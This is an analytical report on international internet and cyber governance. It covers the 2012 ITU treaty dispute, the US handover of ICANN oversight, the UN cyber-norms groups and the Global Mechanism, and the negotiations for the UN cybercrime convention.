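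Russia and several partners, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, drafted a text that would have given all states equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They dropped it soon after it leaked. Four milder passages remained in dispute:

- An article on security, under which states would try to keep international networks secure and robust.
- An article on spam, under which they would try to limit unsolicited bulk messages.
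- A resolution, attached to the treaty but not part of it, that invited the ITU to take up internet matters and gave all governments an equal role in internet governance.
- A sentence in the preamble on the right of states to have access to international telecommunication services, which countries under American sanctions, such as Iran, Sudan and Cuba, particularly wanted.

On the night of 12 December, the chairman asked delegations to raise their nameplates to gauge support for the resolution. He then declared it adopted, and delegates disputed whether this had been a vote. The next evening, Iran requested a formal vote on a sentence in the preamble, which passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States announced almost immediately that it would not sign the treaty. On 14 December, 89 states signed, including Russia, China, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey and most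 of the African states present. Another 55 were entitled to sign but did not, including Japan, Australia, India, Kenya and every EU member.

The dispute was much more about which body had jurisdiction than about the wording of the text, which seems too mild to have caused such a split. Both sides had a point. The text's defenders noted that it excluded the content of messages and that the word "internet" appeared only in the attached resolution. American and European officials worried that a government could cite the spam article to justify inspecting messages. They worried more that any article on security or spam would set a precedent by making these subjects the ITU's business, because they could be outvoted there.

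Gilligan observed that the losing side in a majority vote can refuse to sign the resulting treaty. The majority in Dubai won every contested decision, but the treaty did not bind the states whose agreement the majority most needed. The 89 signatories made up 62 percent of the states entitled to sign, but the home countries of nearly all the largest internet companies outside China did not sign.

The new regulations came into force in January 2015 for the states that had accepted them. The others are still bound by the 1988 version, which also applies between a state that accepted the new text and one that did not. The split had little effect on telephone and internet companies, which exchange traffic under private contracts that neither treaty controls. Its effects were mostly institutional. Two ITU expert groups met between 2017 and 2022 to discuss whether to revise the regulations again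 and could not agree. At the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, some governments proposed reopening the treaty and others proposed ending the reviews. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the multistakeholder model, opposed new negotiations, citing the 2012 split. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had settled the matter.

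### Snowden and the end of the American contract

The American position became harder to defend in June 2013, six months after Dubai, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance. Reports based on the documents showed that the agency had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and on the Brazilian state oil company. This time the United States had fallen out with other democracies, including some that had sided with it in Dubai.

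The technical bodies began to distance themselves from Washington. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and other organizations met in Montevideo and called for ICANN's functions to become more global, with all governments on an equal footing. ICANN's chief executive then agreed with Rousseff to hold a meeting in Brazil.

ICANN still performed its central task under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which checked every change to the root zone before it took effect. No other government had this role. On 14 March 2014 the department announced that it would give up the contract, provided that no government or intergovernmental organization took over its role, which ruled out the ITU.

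The Brazilian meeting, NETmundial, took place in São Paulo that April, with nearly 1,500 participants from 97 countries. Governments, companies, campaigners and engineers queued at separate microphones and spoke in turn. They finished a non-binding statement of principles in two days. Its passages on surveillance were weaker than campaigners had hoped, and it put off the question of whether networks must treat all traffic equally. Russia and Cuba refused to support the statement, and India reserved its position. Their objections could not block it, because the organizers sought rough consensus across the groups and no state had a veto.

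ICANN's participants needed two more years to agree on how to hold its board to account without the contract. Several Republican senators tried to keep the contract, and four American states sued, but a federal judge refused to intervene and it expired at the end of September 2016. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that the charge that the United States controlled the internet lost its force as a result. She managed the transition for the US government, so she is defending her own work. Still, the change was substantial, because the United States gave up a power that it alone held. No other government could block the change or had to ratify it, because it was made through a private contract.

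### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain name system. He wanted it to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, to help cancel the security certificates of websites using them, and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

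Removing .ru from the root zone would gradually have made every .ru address unreachable from abroad, including those of ministries, hospitals and critics of the war. It would have done less damage inside Russia, where a 2019 law had provided for a separate national domain name system.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. He said that ICANN was a technical organization that did not take sides, that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country, and that people needed open internet access to find reliable information. RIPE NCC gave a similar answer. Governments could not have instructed ICANN to comply. Its governmental committee's advice carries special weight only if no government formally objects, and Russia has a seat on the committee. If the American contract had still been in force, Kyiv could have taken its request to Washington, and ICANN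 would have found it much harder to present its refusal as neutral.

Individual companies were free to withdraw from Russia. Cogent and Lumen, two American firms that carry long-distance internet traffic, ended service to Russian customers in March 2022, and many software and payment firms left as well.

The refusal shows a limit of like-minded coalitions. Excluding Russia from a chip-control agreement allows the members to adopt stricter controls, but excluding it from the domain name system would have made the system less useful to everyone in it, because its value lies in giving the same answer everywhere. Exclusion could also have encouraged other governments to build alternatives in case they were next.

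### Elections and a declaration

Russia and China issued a joint statement on 4 February 2022 that called for equal rights in internet governance and a larger role for the ITU. The ITU elected a new secretary-general in Bucharest that autumn. Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister, and the United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, a senior ITU official. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25 on 29 September. A few days later, Russia also lost its seat on the ITU Council, which governs the organization between conferences.

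The vote for secretary-general is weak evidence of the effect of the war, since Bogdan-Martin might well have won anyway. Russia's loss of its Council seat is better evidence, because it had won one at the previous election in 2018. According to Alexander, member states again kept Russia out of the leadership in Doha in November 2026. An elected body can punish a member in this way without expelling it, which Wassenaar's members cannot do. But Russia keeps its membership and its vote, so it can still make proposals on internet governance.

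In April 2022, the United States, the European Commission and about 60 other governments published the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. The US administration had first planned an "alliance", but campaigners who saw the draft in late 2021 warned that an alliance limited to approved countries would itself divide the internet. The declaration was instead open to any government that shared its principles. Its supporters promised to protect human rights online, avoid shutting down the internet and uphold the multistakeholder model, but they set up no secretariat or reporting procedure.

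If a smaller, friendlier group can agree on more, the declaration should have been more ambitious than a universal text. But most of its supporters had already accepted its principles elsewhere, so it required little new of them. India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia did not join. The camps differed slightly from those of 2012, since Argentina had signed the Dubai treaty and now also supported the declaration.

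### How the 2025 review reached consensus

The IGF's mandate was due to end in 2025, when the UN General Assembly held its twenty-year review of the Tunis summit. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former member of ICANN's board, describes the talks in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. They began with a discussion paper in June 2025, and by early December most governments seemed content with a second revised draft. Then they went through it line by line, and by 11 December most of its 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which meant that someone objected. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, who led the talks, circulated a new version that would stand unless someone protested by a deadline. Several governments challenged 55 paragraphs, and the United States announced that it could not support the document. A compromise attempted over the weekend also failed. The president of the General Assembly rewrote the text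 overnight and presented it on 16 December, as the closing meeting opened.

Governments mainly disagreed about money and their own role. The G77, a group of developing countries that makes up two thirds of the Assembly, wanted a new way of financing digital infrastructure. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that the United States opposed any new mechanism, while the EU preferred to coordinate existing ones. Russia and some G77 governments wanted a governmental track inside the IGF that could negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF rejected this because it would have made an open forum more like a UN committee. According to Kleinwächter, though, nobody challenged the proposal to make the IGF permanent.

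The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 17 December. Its rules required only a simple majority, but each side had reasons to choose consensus. The G77 could probably have passed a stronger text on its own, but it wanted money and technology from the countries it would have outvoted. The United States had voted against the resolution that prepared the review in April 2025 and had threatened to call a vote on the final document. A group of leading American technology organizations then urged the State Department in a letter to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder model. The United States did not ask for a vote, though it was willing to be isolated on another issue that day. *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text*, a United Nations press release, reports that only the United States and Argentina voted against a resolution on the rights of persons with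 disabilities, which passed with 176 votes.

The document was easier to agree on because it is not binding and governments could reject individual passages while letting the whole text pass. The two ambassadors also kept some of the most divisive subjects out of it, including digital taxation and online censorship. War and cyberattacks belonged to the separate UN groups on state conduct, and when Ukraine raised the war, Russia replied that other UN bodies dealt with such matters. Kleinwächter calls the result "the lowest level, where adversaries could agree". Underdal's law would predict much the same, but the text does more than preserve the existing situation, because the IGF would otherwise have lost its mandate.

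### What the governments disowned

Several governments used their speeches to list the parts of the text they did not accept. The United States, Russia and Iran rejected overlapping parts for different reasons, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

| Subject | United States | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Rejected as a threat to free speech | Rejected, because states never agreed on the idea of "information integrity" | Rejected with the rest of the human rights section |
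| Human rights | Supported fundamental rights in general terms | Rejected a wider role for the UN human rights office | Rejected as outside the summit's mandate |
| Gender | Rejected as a divisive theme | No objection | Rejected, along with sexual and reproductive health |
| Sanctions | Defended as lawful | Welcomed the criticism of them | Wanted stronger criticism |
| Role of governments | Rejected anything that makes international governance of the internet legitimate | No objection | Wanted a defined form of cooperation among governments |

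All three rejected the passage on disinformation, so the agreement survived the split between Russia and the West but left out three of the governments most relevant to that subject. Iran also refused to be bound by the paragraph against internet shutdowns. The United States opposed references to the UN's scientific panel on AI and to the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that the UN adopted in 2024. Ukraine sided with the United States on sanctions, and Argentina shared the US objections to the passages on gender and disinformation. *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) remarks on how often the United States and Russia objected to similar paragraphs. The alignments of 2022 no longer predicted which governments would oppose which passages.

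The parts that everyone accepted are carefully vague in places. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), states reaffirm "enhanced cooperation" and recall a working group that discussed it, without defining the term. They ask the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", which could mean a new negotiating track or an extra session at the annual meeting. They invite the ITU to set up an internal task force on financing that will report in 2027. They make the IGF a permanent UN forum with a stable secretariat, but leave the Secretary-General to propose sources of sustainable funding by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026.

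UN officials estimated the initial costs of the permanent IGF at about $1.4 million, including six posts. They warned that they could carry out the decision only if the UN had enough cash.

### The American withdrawal

Three weeks later, on 7 January 2026, the review lost part of its support when President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them in the UN system. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which hosts the IGF's secretariat; UN Women, which has a role in carrying out the review; and the UN Conference on Trade and Development, whose staff support the commission that monitors the results. Payne and McDonald write that the United States also left the UN Economic and Social Council, but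 the list includes only four of the council's regional commissions, not the council itself.

For UN bodies, withdrawal means that American officials stop taking part and stop paying, as far as the law allows. The financial effect is hard to isolate because member states pay a single assessed sum into the UN's regular budget, so a government can defund one department only by withholding part of that sum. The United States owes 22 percent of the budget and was already behind on its payments. The UN was short of money before the order, as the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Trump Pulls US From 31 Bodies in UN, Already in Fiscal Peril* (2026) reflects. The IGF had been funded mainly by voluntary contributions from governments and from organizations such as the Internet Society. Now that it is permanent, more of its staff depend on the UN's regular budget, whose largest contributor does not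 pay reliably.

Trump's order also covers like-minded groups. The United States is leaving the Freedom Online Coalition, whose member governments defend human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Washington had been a leading supporter of the coalition since it began in 2011. Coalitions based on shared values, like universal bodies, can lose members when governments change.

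The ITU is not on the list, and the United States still participates in it. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that she received 164 of 173 votes in Doha. The United States also won seats on the ITU Council and on the board that interprets the rules for radio spectrum. Alexander notes that Europe and the Trump administration still cooperate there despite their other quarrels. The United States remains in the body whose 2012 treaty it refused to sign, but has withdrawn from the UN department that runs the IGF, the multistakeholder forum it says it supports. A plausible reason is that the ITU's decisions on frequencies and satellite positions directly affect American companies, whereas the IGF only holds discussions.

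### Success or absorption

Kleinwächter regards the review as a modest success for multistakeholder governance. He counts 51 references to stakeholders and the multistakeholder approach in its 127 paragraphs, against 19 in the 71 paragraphs of the 2015 review and 22 in the 122 paragraphs of the Tunis text. That is about two references for every five paragraphs, up from about one for every six in the Tunis text. Word counts are a poor measure of power, however, and governments excluded everyone else from the final negotiations on these passages. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, also thinks the review deepened the multistakeholder approach. Payne and McDonald more cautiously describe a defensive success, in which supporters of the existing model kept what they had.

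The Internet Governance Project sees the same decision as a transfer of the IGF into the UN bureaucracy. It had wanted the summit process to end so that the IGF could become independent, like ICANN. It asks whether the IGF will act as a "multistakeholder virus" inside the UN or whether being absorbed will make internet governance more multilateral. It does not object to the dialogue among governments, provided that ministers then discuss their positions with everyone else. Governments that want more control can also find support in the text. RCC, an organization of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists support for a "multilateral approach" to internet governance among its points, although the wording may partly reflect translation.

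The two readings are partly compatible. The UN has absorbed the IGF, which never had the power to decide anything, while ICANN, the address registries and the standards groups remain outside the UN. States that wanted control of names and addresses in 2012 have gained a promise of dialogue. But governments can now influence the IGF more easily because its staff and budget depend on them. Those that want a negotiating track can propose one again at each budget or review until 2035.

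The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) opens its first annual meeting as a permanent body in Nairobi on 14 December 2026. The forum's *IGF 2026 schedule* (2026) lists 359 sessions. The governments' dialogue has no agreed format, and its organizers will have to decide who may speak and whether it may produce a text.

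## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace: rival UN groups and their merger

Governments left cyberattacks out of the 2025 internet review because other UN talks already dealt with them. Those talks cover what states may do to each other through computer networks, such as spying, sabotage or cutting off a rival's electricity. Russia put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998, and for most of the next twenty years a small committee of experts handled it. After that committee broke down in 2017, Russia and the United States each persuaded the Assembly to set up a body of its own design. All UN members agreed on a single permanent forum in July 2025, more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

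### Eleven norms

A Group of Governmental Experts is a UN committee of officials from a limited number of states, which the Secretary-General chooses with regional balance in mind. The experts meet in private and need consensus to issue a report. The UN convened six such groups on cyber issues between 2004 and 2021, and their size grew from 15 members to 25. The five permanent members of the Security Council had seats on all of them.

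In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. Two years later a group of 20 agreed on eleven norms. States should:

1. cooperate to keep cyberspace stable and secure;
2. consider all the relevant information before they blame anyone for an incident;
3. not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations;
4. help each other against criminal and terrorist use of networks;
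5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
6. not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help;
9. secure supply chains and try to stop the spread of malicious tools;
10. report software vulnerabilities responsibly;
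11. not attack other states' computer emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

The norms are voluntary, and no UN body checks whether states follow them. The experts, including American and Russian officials, agreed on them in talks between July 2014 and June 2015, soon after Russia annexed Crimea and while the American and Russian governments were imposing sanctions on each other. In December 2015 the General Assembly asked all states to be guided by the norms. That month hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that the United States and Britain later blamed on Russian military intelligence.

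### The breakdown of 2017

The next group had 25 members and tried to settle how international law applies to cyber operations, not just that it does. The draft covered the right of self-defence against armed attack, international humanitarian law, which limits what armies may do in war, and countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. The experts finished in June 2017 without a report. Cuba's expert objected publicly that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and legitimize the use of force as punishment. Russia and China shared many of these objections. Michele Markoff, the American expert, concluded that governments unwilling to affirm the rules wanted to be free to act without limits.

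Both sides had a case. Humanitarian law forbids armies to attack hospitals, and leaving that law out of the text makes it easier to argue that wiping a hospital's computers is allowed. But it is often hard to prove who launched a cyberattack, and if states may strike back on their own evidence, those with the best intelligence services and the strongest armed forces gain the most.

### Two groups for one subject

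In 2018 Russia took the dispute to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and proposed an Open-Ended Working Group that every UN member could join. Its draft also listed thirteen norms instead of eleven, which annoyed several governments that had negotiated the original eleven. The United States proposed another group of 25 experts.

That December the Assembly passed both the Russian proposal, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, and the American one, by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a chapter from the UN's disarmament research institute. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 states must have voted for both. The Russian proposal gave a seat to many developing countries that had never had one among the experts. Russia gained support by letting every state in, whereas governments that change forums often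 want to leave reluctant states behind.

Both bodies worked by consensus, so a majority could create a group but not decide its conclusions. Both reported in 2021. The open group finished first, in March, with the UN General Assembly's *Final Substantive Report* (2021), which allowed all UN members to reaffirm norms that most had played no part in writing. The group also agreed on principles for *capacity-building*, the UN's term for training and other help to countries with weak cyber defences, and paid particular attention to attacks on medical facilities during the pandemic. But to reach consensus it dropped any reference to humanitarian law, and its chairman moved proposals that lacked agreement into a summary under his own name.

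The 25 experts finished in May. They wrote guidance on how to carry out each of the eleven norms. They also agreed that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not encourage conflict. The small group therefore went further on the issue that had caused its predecessor to fail. American, Russian and Chinese experts all took part, so leaving out reluctant states cannot explain this. Privacy, specialist knowledge and the smaller number of people who could object probably helped.

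### The open group in wartime

Russia arranged a successor to the first open group before that group had finished. In late 2020 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved Russia's resolution for a second open group, with a five-year term, by 104 votes to 50. The new group held its organizational session in June 2021 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, eight months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

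By then the group was stuck on which non-governmental organizations could attend. Any state could object to a company, university or campaign group that applied, and in the first open group these objections had kept the vast majority of applicants out of the formal sessions. Western governments wanted better access and would not adopt a programme of work until they had it, because the terms would have been harder to reopen afterwards. In April 2022, two months into the war, Gafoor offered a compromise. States kept the right to object, but he encouraged them to use it sparingly and, if they wished, to tell him their general reasons. Accredited organizations could attend formal sessions and speak at a session set aside for them. States accepted this and the work went ahead.

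States disagreed more deeply over a binding treaty. Russia, Iran and Pakistan, among others, wanted the UN to be able to negotiate legally binding rules, and in 2023 Russia and a few allies circulated an outline for a convention. Their best argument is that a state breaks no law by ignoring a voluntary norm. Western governments replied that existing international law already binds states in cyberspace and that governments should carry out the agreed norms before writing new ones. They also distrusted the Russian idea of "information security", which covers online content as well as computer systems and could help governments justify censorship. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, suggested first reviewing the existing norms and how the law applies, then deciding whether anything is missing.

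France led the rival plan, a *Programme of Action* that it had proposed with Egypt and about 40 other states in 2020. The programme would be a permanent UN platform to help states carry out the existing norms. In December 2022 the Assembly again voted on competing resolutions. The French text had 74 sponsors and, according to Mráz and Filipová, provided for a conference in 2026 to establish the programme. The Russian text had 28 sponsors and called on states to work out all such proposals by consensus inside the open group.

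| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Russian: first open group | 119 | 46 | 14 |
| 2018, American: new expert group | 138 | 12 | 16 |
| 2020, Russian: second open group (committee vote) | 104 | 50 | 20 |
| 2022, French: Programme of Action | 156 | 7 | 14 |
| 2022, Russian: keep proposals in the open group | 112 | 52 | 8 |

Votes on Russia's resolutions hardly changed after the invasion. Support was seven votes lower in 2022 than in 2018 and opposition six votes higher, and because the texts were different, even this small shift may have had little to do with the war. At least 75 states voted for both rival resolutions in 2022, which suggests that many governments did not see the choice between the two plans as a choice between Russia and the West.

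### The bargain over one body

The two resolutions of 2022 made it likely that the UN would again have two cyber forums once the open group ended. Small delegations had struggled to follow two sets of meetings before 2021 and did not want to do so again. Russia also had a reason to compromise, because the French plan had won 156 votes and could have gone ahead without Russian consent. Russia had preferred time-limited groups at the open group's first session, but by the fourth, in March 2023, it supported a permanent body, and it later backed a proposal for a permanent open-ended group. It may have had other motives, but the timing fits Morse and Keohane's account, in which a credible outside option normally wins a concession.

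Gafoor left the hardest questions until last. In 2023 states agreed on a single permanent body, in 2024 they agreed on most of its structure, and on 11 July 2025 they adopted a final report that settled the rest. States had divided roughly as follows, though many took ideas from both sides.

| Question | France and its partners | Russia and its partners | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Programme of Action | Renewed open group, later a permanent one | Permanent body with a new name |
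| Main purpose | Carry out existing norms | Develop new rules, including binding ones | Either is possible, but neither has its own group |
| Thematic groups | Practical problems that cut across subjects | Separate groups for subjects such as law and norms | Two cross-cutting groups, one on capacity-building |
| Non-governmental organizations | Wider access | Standard UN accreditation | States may still object, with more openness and consultation |

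France's side gave up the name, the separate conference and a body devoted to carrying out the norms. Russia's side gave up a mandate to negotiate a treaty and the separate groups on law and norms. Latin American countries such as Brazil and Argentina had pressed for more work on capacity-building, which got its own group. States also left out a detailed review of how each state carries out the norms and China's idea of a UN mechanism for cooperation on attribution (establishing who was behind an attack).

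Russia's most important term was that the new body would decide by consensus. Israel, Britain, China and South Africa also defended this principle in the talks, though some delegations warned that consensus could give every state a veto. Portugal suggested falling back on a majority vote when only a few states objected to a non-governmental organization, but the final report contains no such exception.

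The UN General Assembly approved the plan without a vote on 1 December 2025 in its resolution *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025). The forum is usually called the Global Mechanism. Its much longer official name combines the title of the resolutions Russia had sponsored since 1998, about developments in information technology and international security, with the phrase "advancing responsible State behaviour" from the American resolution of 2018.

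### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Mechanism held its organizational session in New York on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, to chair it for two years. Russia and Iran asked for changes to the draft agenda, and the meeting ended without an agenda or agreement on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The think tank interface points out in *From launch to delivery* that disputes over procedure matter more in a permanent body because the first decisions will set precedents. Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns for human rights online, warned that treating consensus as unanimity could slow the work and make it less ambitious.

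López settled both matters in private consultations. At the first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July, states adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection, as UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records. López confirmed Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that all member states should have elected or explicitly approved these leaders.

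The old disputes returned within the week. Canada, Norway and Italy were among the states that raised the issue of objections to non-governmental organizations, while others answered that the agreed rules allow such objections and help keep the discussions from becoming political. The Russian delegation again called for binding agreements, according to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. Delegates also discussed ransomware, undersea cables and the use of AI to find software flaws faster.

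UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. López has gathered a pool of experts for them and sent out guiding questions. Because the meetings mix online and in-person participation, they count as informal under UN practice. Delegates can therefore talk more freely, but the plenary has to adopt any formal result.

### The price of keeping everyone

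The talks kept all their members through the war, and the list of norms still has eleven entries. The second open group mainly produced practical measures, especially a global directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. On the plenary's last day, Zimbabwe's delegate called the directory one of the group's most practical achievements (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications*, 2026). It could help prevent a misunderstanding from escalating. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the directory has little depth, since a state only has to name a contact and can ignore calls.

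States had already failed to agree on the law in 2017, with only 25 experts and almost five years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither side had a text that the other was close to accepting, so the lack of new commitments was not simply the result of keeping Russia in the talks. The French side did give up the chance to create the Programme of Action by majority vote, probably with stronger reviews of how states carry out the norms. Russia and a few others might have stayed away from a programme created that way.

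Their absence would have mattered because the norms are mainly about restraint and achieve little if the states most often accused of attacks are outside. Yet including Russia has not restrained it much. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems there and in several other European countries. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which was then a member of the open group and had accepted the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Meyer (2026) argues in *Global Cyber Security*, an analysis for the foundation ICT4Peace, that new technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to write norms.

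The consensus rule keeps Russia from removing the norms on its own, as with the Wassenaar lists, and it lets Western governments block a treaty. But the Mechanism's permanence has a less obvious disadvantage for the majority, because the Mechanism continues whether or not its members agree on anything. When the groups had fixed terms, the Assembly had to decide every few years what came next, and states could use that vote to put pressure on each other. The Assembly could still vote to start something else, but few governments are likely to want that soon after the effort to end the parallel tracks. The Mechanism's first review conference, due in 2030, can create new thematic groups, on a treaty or on carrying out the norms, if no state blocks consensus.

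## Cybercrime: the Budapest Convention and the UN convention that Russia proposed

In the UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace, Russia and the Western governments could each block the other. In the UN's cybercrime talks, two thirds of the states voting could settle a disputed point over anyone's objection. These talks aimed to produce a binding treaty on crimes such as hacking, online fraud and the sharing of child abuse images. Russia had asked for them over Western opposition, and it invaded Ukraine within days of their opening. The resulting treaty is much closer to the Budapest Convention, a European treaty that Russia had refused to sign, than to the draft Russia proposed.

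### The Budapest Convention

A gang in one country can defraud people in a second by using email accounts with a company in a third. Police investigating the fraud need the company's records before it deletes them, but they have no powers abroad. Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, each party makes the same acts criminal, so that none has to refuse a request for help because the act is legal at home. Each also gives its police the same powers, such as ordering a company to preserve data or hand it over, searching computers and intercepting messages. The parties then use these powers on each other's behalf.

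The powers cover any crime committed with a computer and electronic evidence of any other crime, such as a text message in a murder case. Article 15 requires each party's law to protect human rights adequately, including through proportionality and independent supervision.

Countries outside Europe can join the Budapest Convention only by invitation. As Propp and Kennedy-Mayo explain in *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), officials first examine the applicant's criminal law and safeguards. All existing parties and two thirds of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must then agree. Even so, the convention had more than 80 parties by 2026, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. China and India have stayed out, and some governments in Africa and Asia see the convention as a European project. South Africa helped negotiate the convention and signed it, but never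 ratified it because of concerns about sovereignty.

Russia, a member of the Council of Europe until its expulsion in 2022, took part in drafting the Budapest Convention but was the only member that never signed it. Its stated objection was to article 32(b), which lets one party's police access data stored in another party's territory without asking that party's government, if someone with the legal right to disclose the data consents. If a suspect in Poland lets Polish police into his mailbox, they may read it even if the server is in Portugal. Russian officials called this a threat to national sovereignty.

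They had some reason to be wary, because in 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured a password and copied files from computers in Russia without the Russian authorities' permission. Russia's security service later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Article 32(b) would not have allowed the operation, because the hackers had not consented. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the convention, writes in Just Security that G8 ministers, including Russia's, had already agreed on the provision in Moscow in 1999. He thinks that Russia wanted states to control information and had little interest in helping foreign police. Seger is defending a treaty he worked on for years, but Russia's drafts support his point about state control of information.

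### Russia's campaign for a UN treaty

Russia lobbied for a global treaty at a UN crime congress in Brazil in 2010. It got an expert group instead, which met seven times between 2011 and 2021 without agreeing that the world needed such a treaty. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an article by the independent Russian news site Meduza, traces the first draft to a conference of security services in St Petersburg in 2016. Russia sent a version to all UN members in October 2017 and a revised one to the negotiators in 2021.

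These texts covered far more than hacking. The draft that Russia offered as the basis for negotiation would have outlawed incitement to "subversive" and extremist activities, as well as the use of digital data to mislead a user (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, 2026). A government could apply offences this vague to almost any online criticism.

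Western governments replied that countries should join the Budapest Convention and that police forces needed training more than another treaty. Russia and China called Budapest a tool of Western interests, whatever its content. This argument persuaded many governments that had not helped to write the convention and could join only if every existing party agreed. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiating a new treaty. More states opposed or abstained than voted in favour, but the resolution needed only a simple majority of the votes cast.

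### The day of the invasion

The pandemic delayed the talks, and the negotiating committee opened its first session in New York on 24 February 2022, hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. According to GI-TOC, a Geneva-based research organization on organized crime that followed the meeting, many delegates condemned the invasion. The United States, Australia and France, which spoke for the EU, asked how anyone could negotiate with Russia in such conditions and pointed to reports of cyberattacks in Ukraine. The Russian delegation told them not to politicize the committee's work. The chair, the Algerian ambassador Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, urged delegates to turn to the agenda, and they did. Four days later a Russian delegate, speaking for foreign minister Sergey Lavrov, listed non-interference in other states' affairs among the principles of the future treaty.

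The states that had opposed the talks in 2019 still took part, and some took leading positions. The voting rule gave them a strong reason to do so. Russia had wanted the committee to decide by simple majority, but in 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Brazilian proposal that required two thirds of the states present and voting for substantive decisions, once efforts to reach consensus had failed.

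The 2019 vote shows the effect of this change. The 79 states that supported Russia's resolution cast 57 percent of the votes, which was enough to start the talks but short of the two-thirds needed to adopt a treaty. Forty votes against would have blocked any text that only those 79 supported, and 60 states had opposed the resolution. But the rule counts only states that are present and vote, so if the 60 had walked out in protest, the 79 could have adopted a treaty without them.

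Time pressure was another reason for Western governments to stay. The committee asked for draft articles on crimes and police powers by 8 April 2022, barely a month after the session ended. GI-TOC pointed out that this favoured governments that already had a text, either Russia's full draft or an existing framework such as the Budapest Convention. If Western governments had left, nobody would have been there to press for the Budapest wording.

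The two-thirds rule also pushed both sides to look for partners. Under consensus, Russia could have held out for its list of offences until the others accepted it or gave up, but here it needed two thirds of the votes. Western governments could not form a blocking third by themselves, so they needed Latin American, African and Asian states, many of which wanted a treaty that would help them obtain evidence and train their police. By early 2024 Canada was presenting proposals on behalf of 66 states and the EU. Those 66 states could have blocked a text even if all 193 UN members had voted, because the other 127 would have been just short of two thirds.

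Pavlova and colleagues regret that, by taking part, the United States and its partners lent legitimacy to a process they had opposed and put at risk their aim of keeping the Budapest Convention as the main framework. They also think these governments defeated most of the Russian proposals by working from the inside.

### From Russia's draft to the final text

The committee meant to finish in February 2024, but that session ended without agreement on which crimes the treaty should cover. It met again in New York that summer and adopted a text that takes most of its structure from the Budapest Convention.

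| Subject | Budapest Convention | What Russia sought | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | Nine, including hacking, fraud and copyright infringement | A much longer list, including extremism, subversion, and arms and drug trafficking | Eleven: the Budapest list without copyright, plus grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
| Evidence | Help with electronic evidence of any crime | Broad exchange, controlled by governments | Help with the treaty's own offences and any crime that carries four years in prison or more |
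| Data stored abroad | Police may reach it if an entitled person consents | No such access | No such provision |
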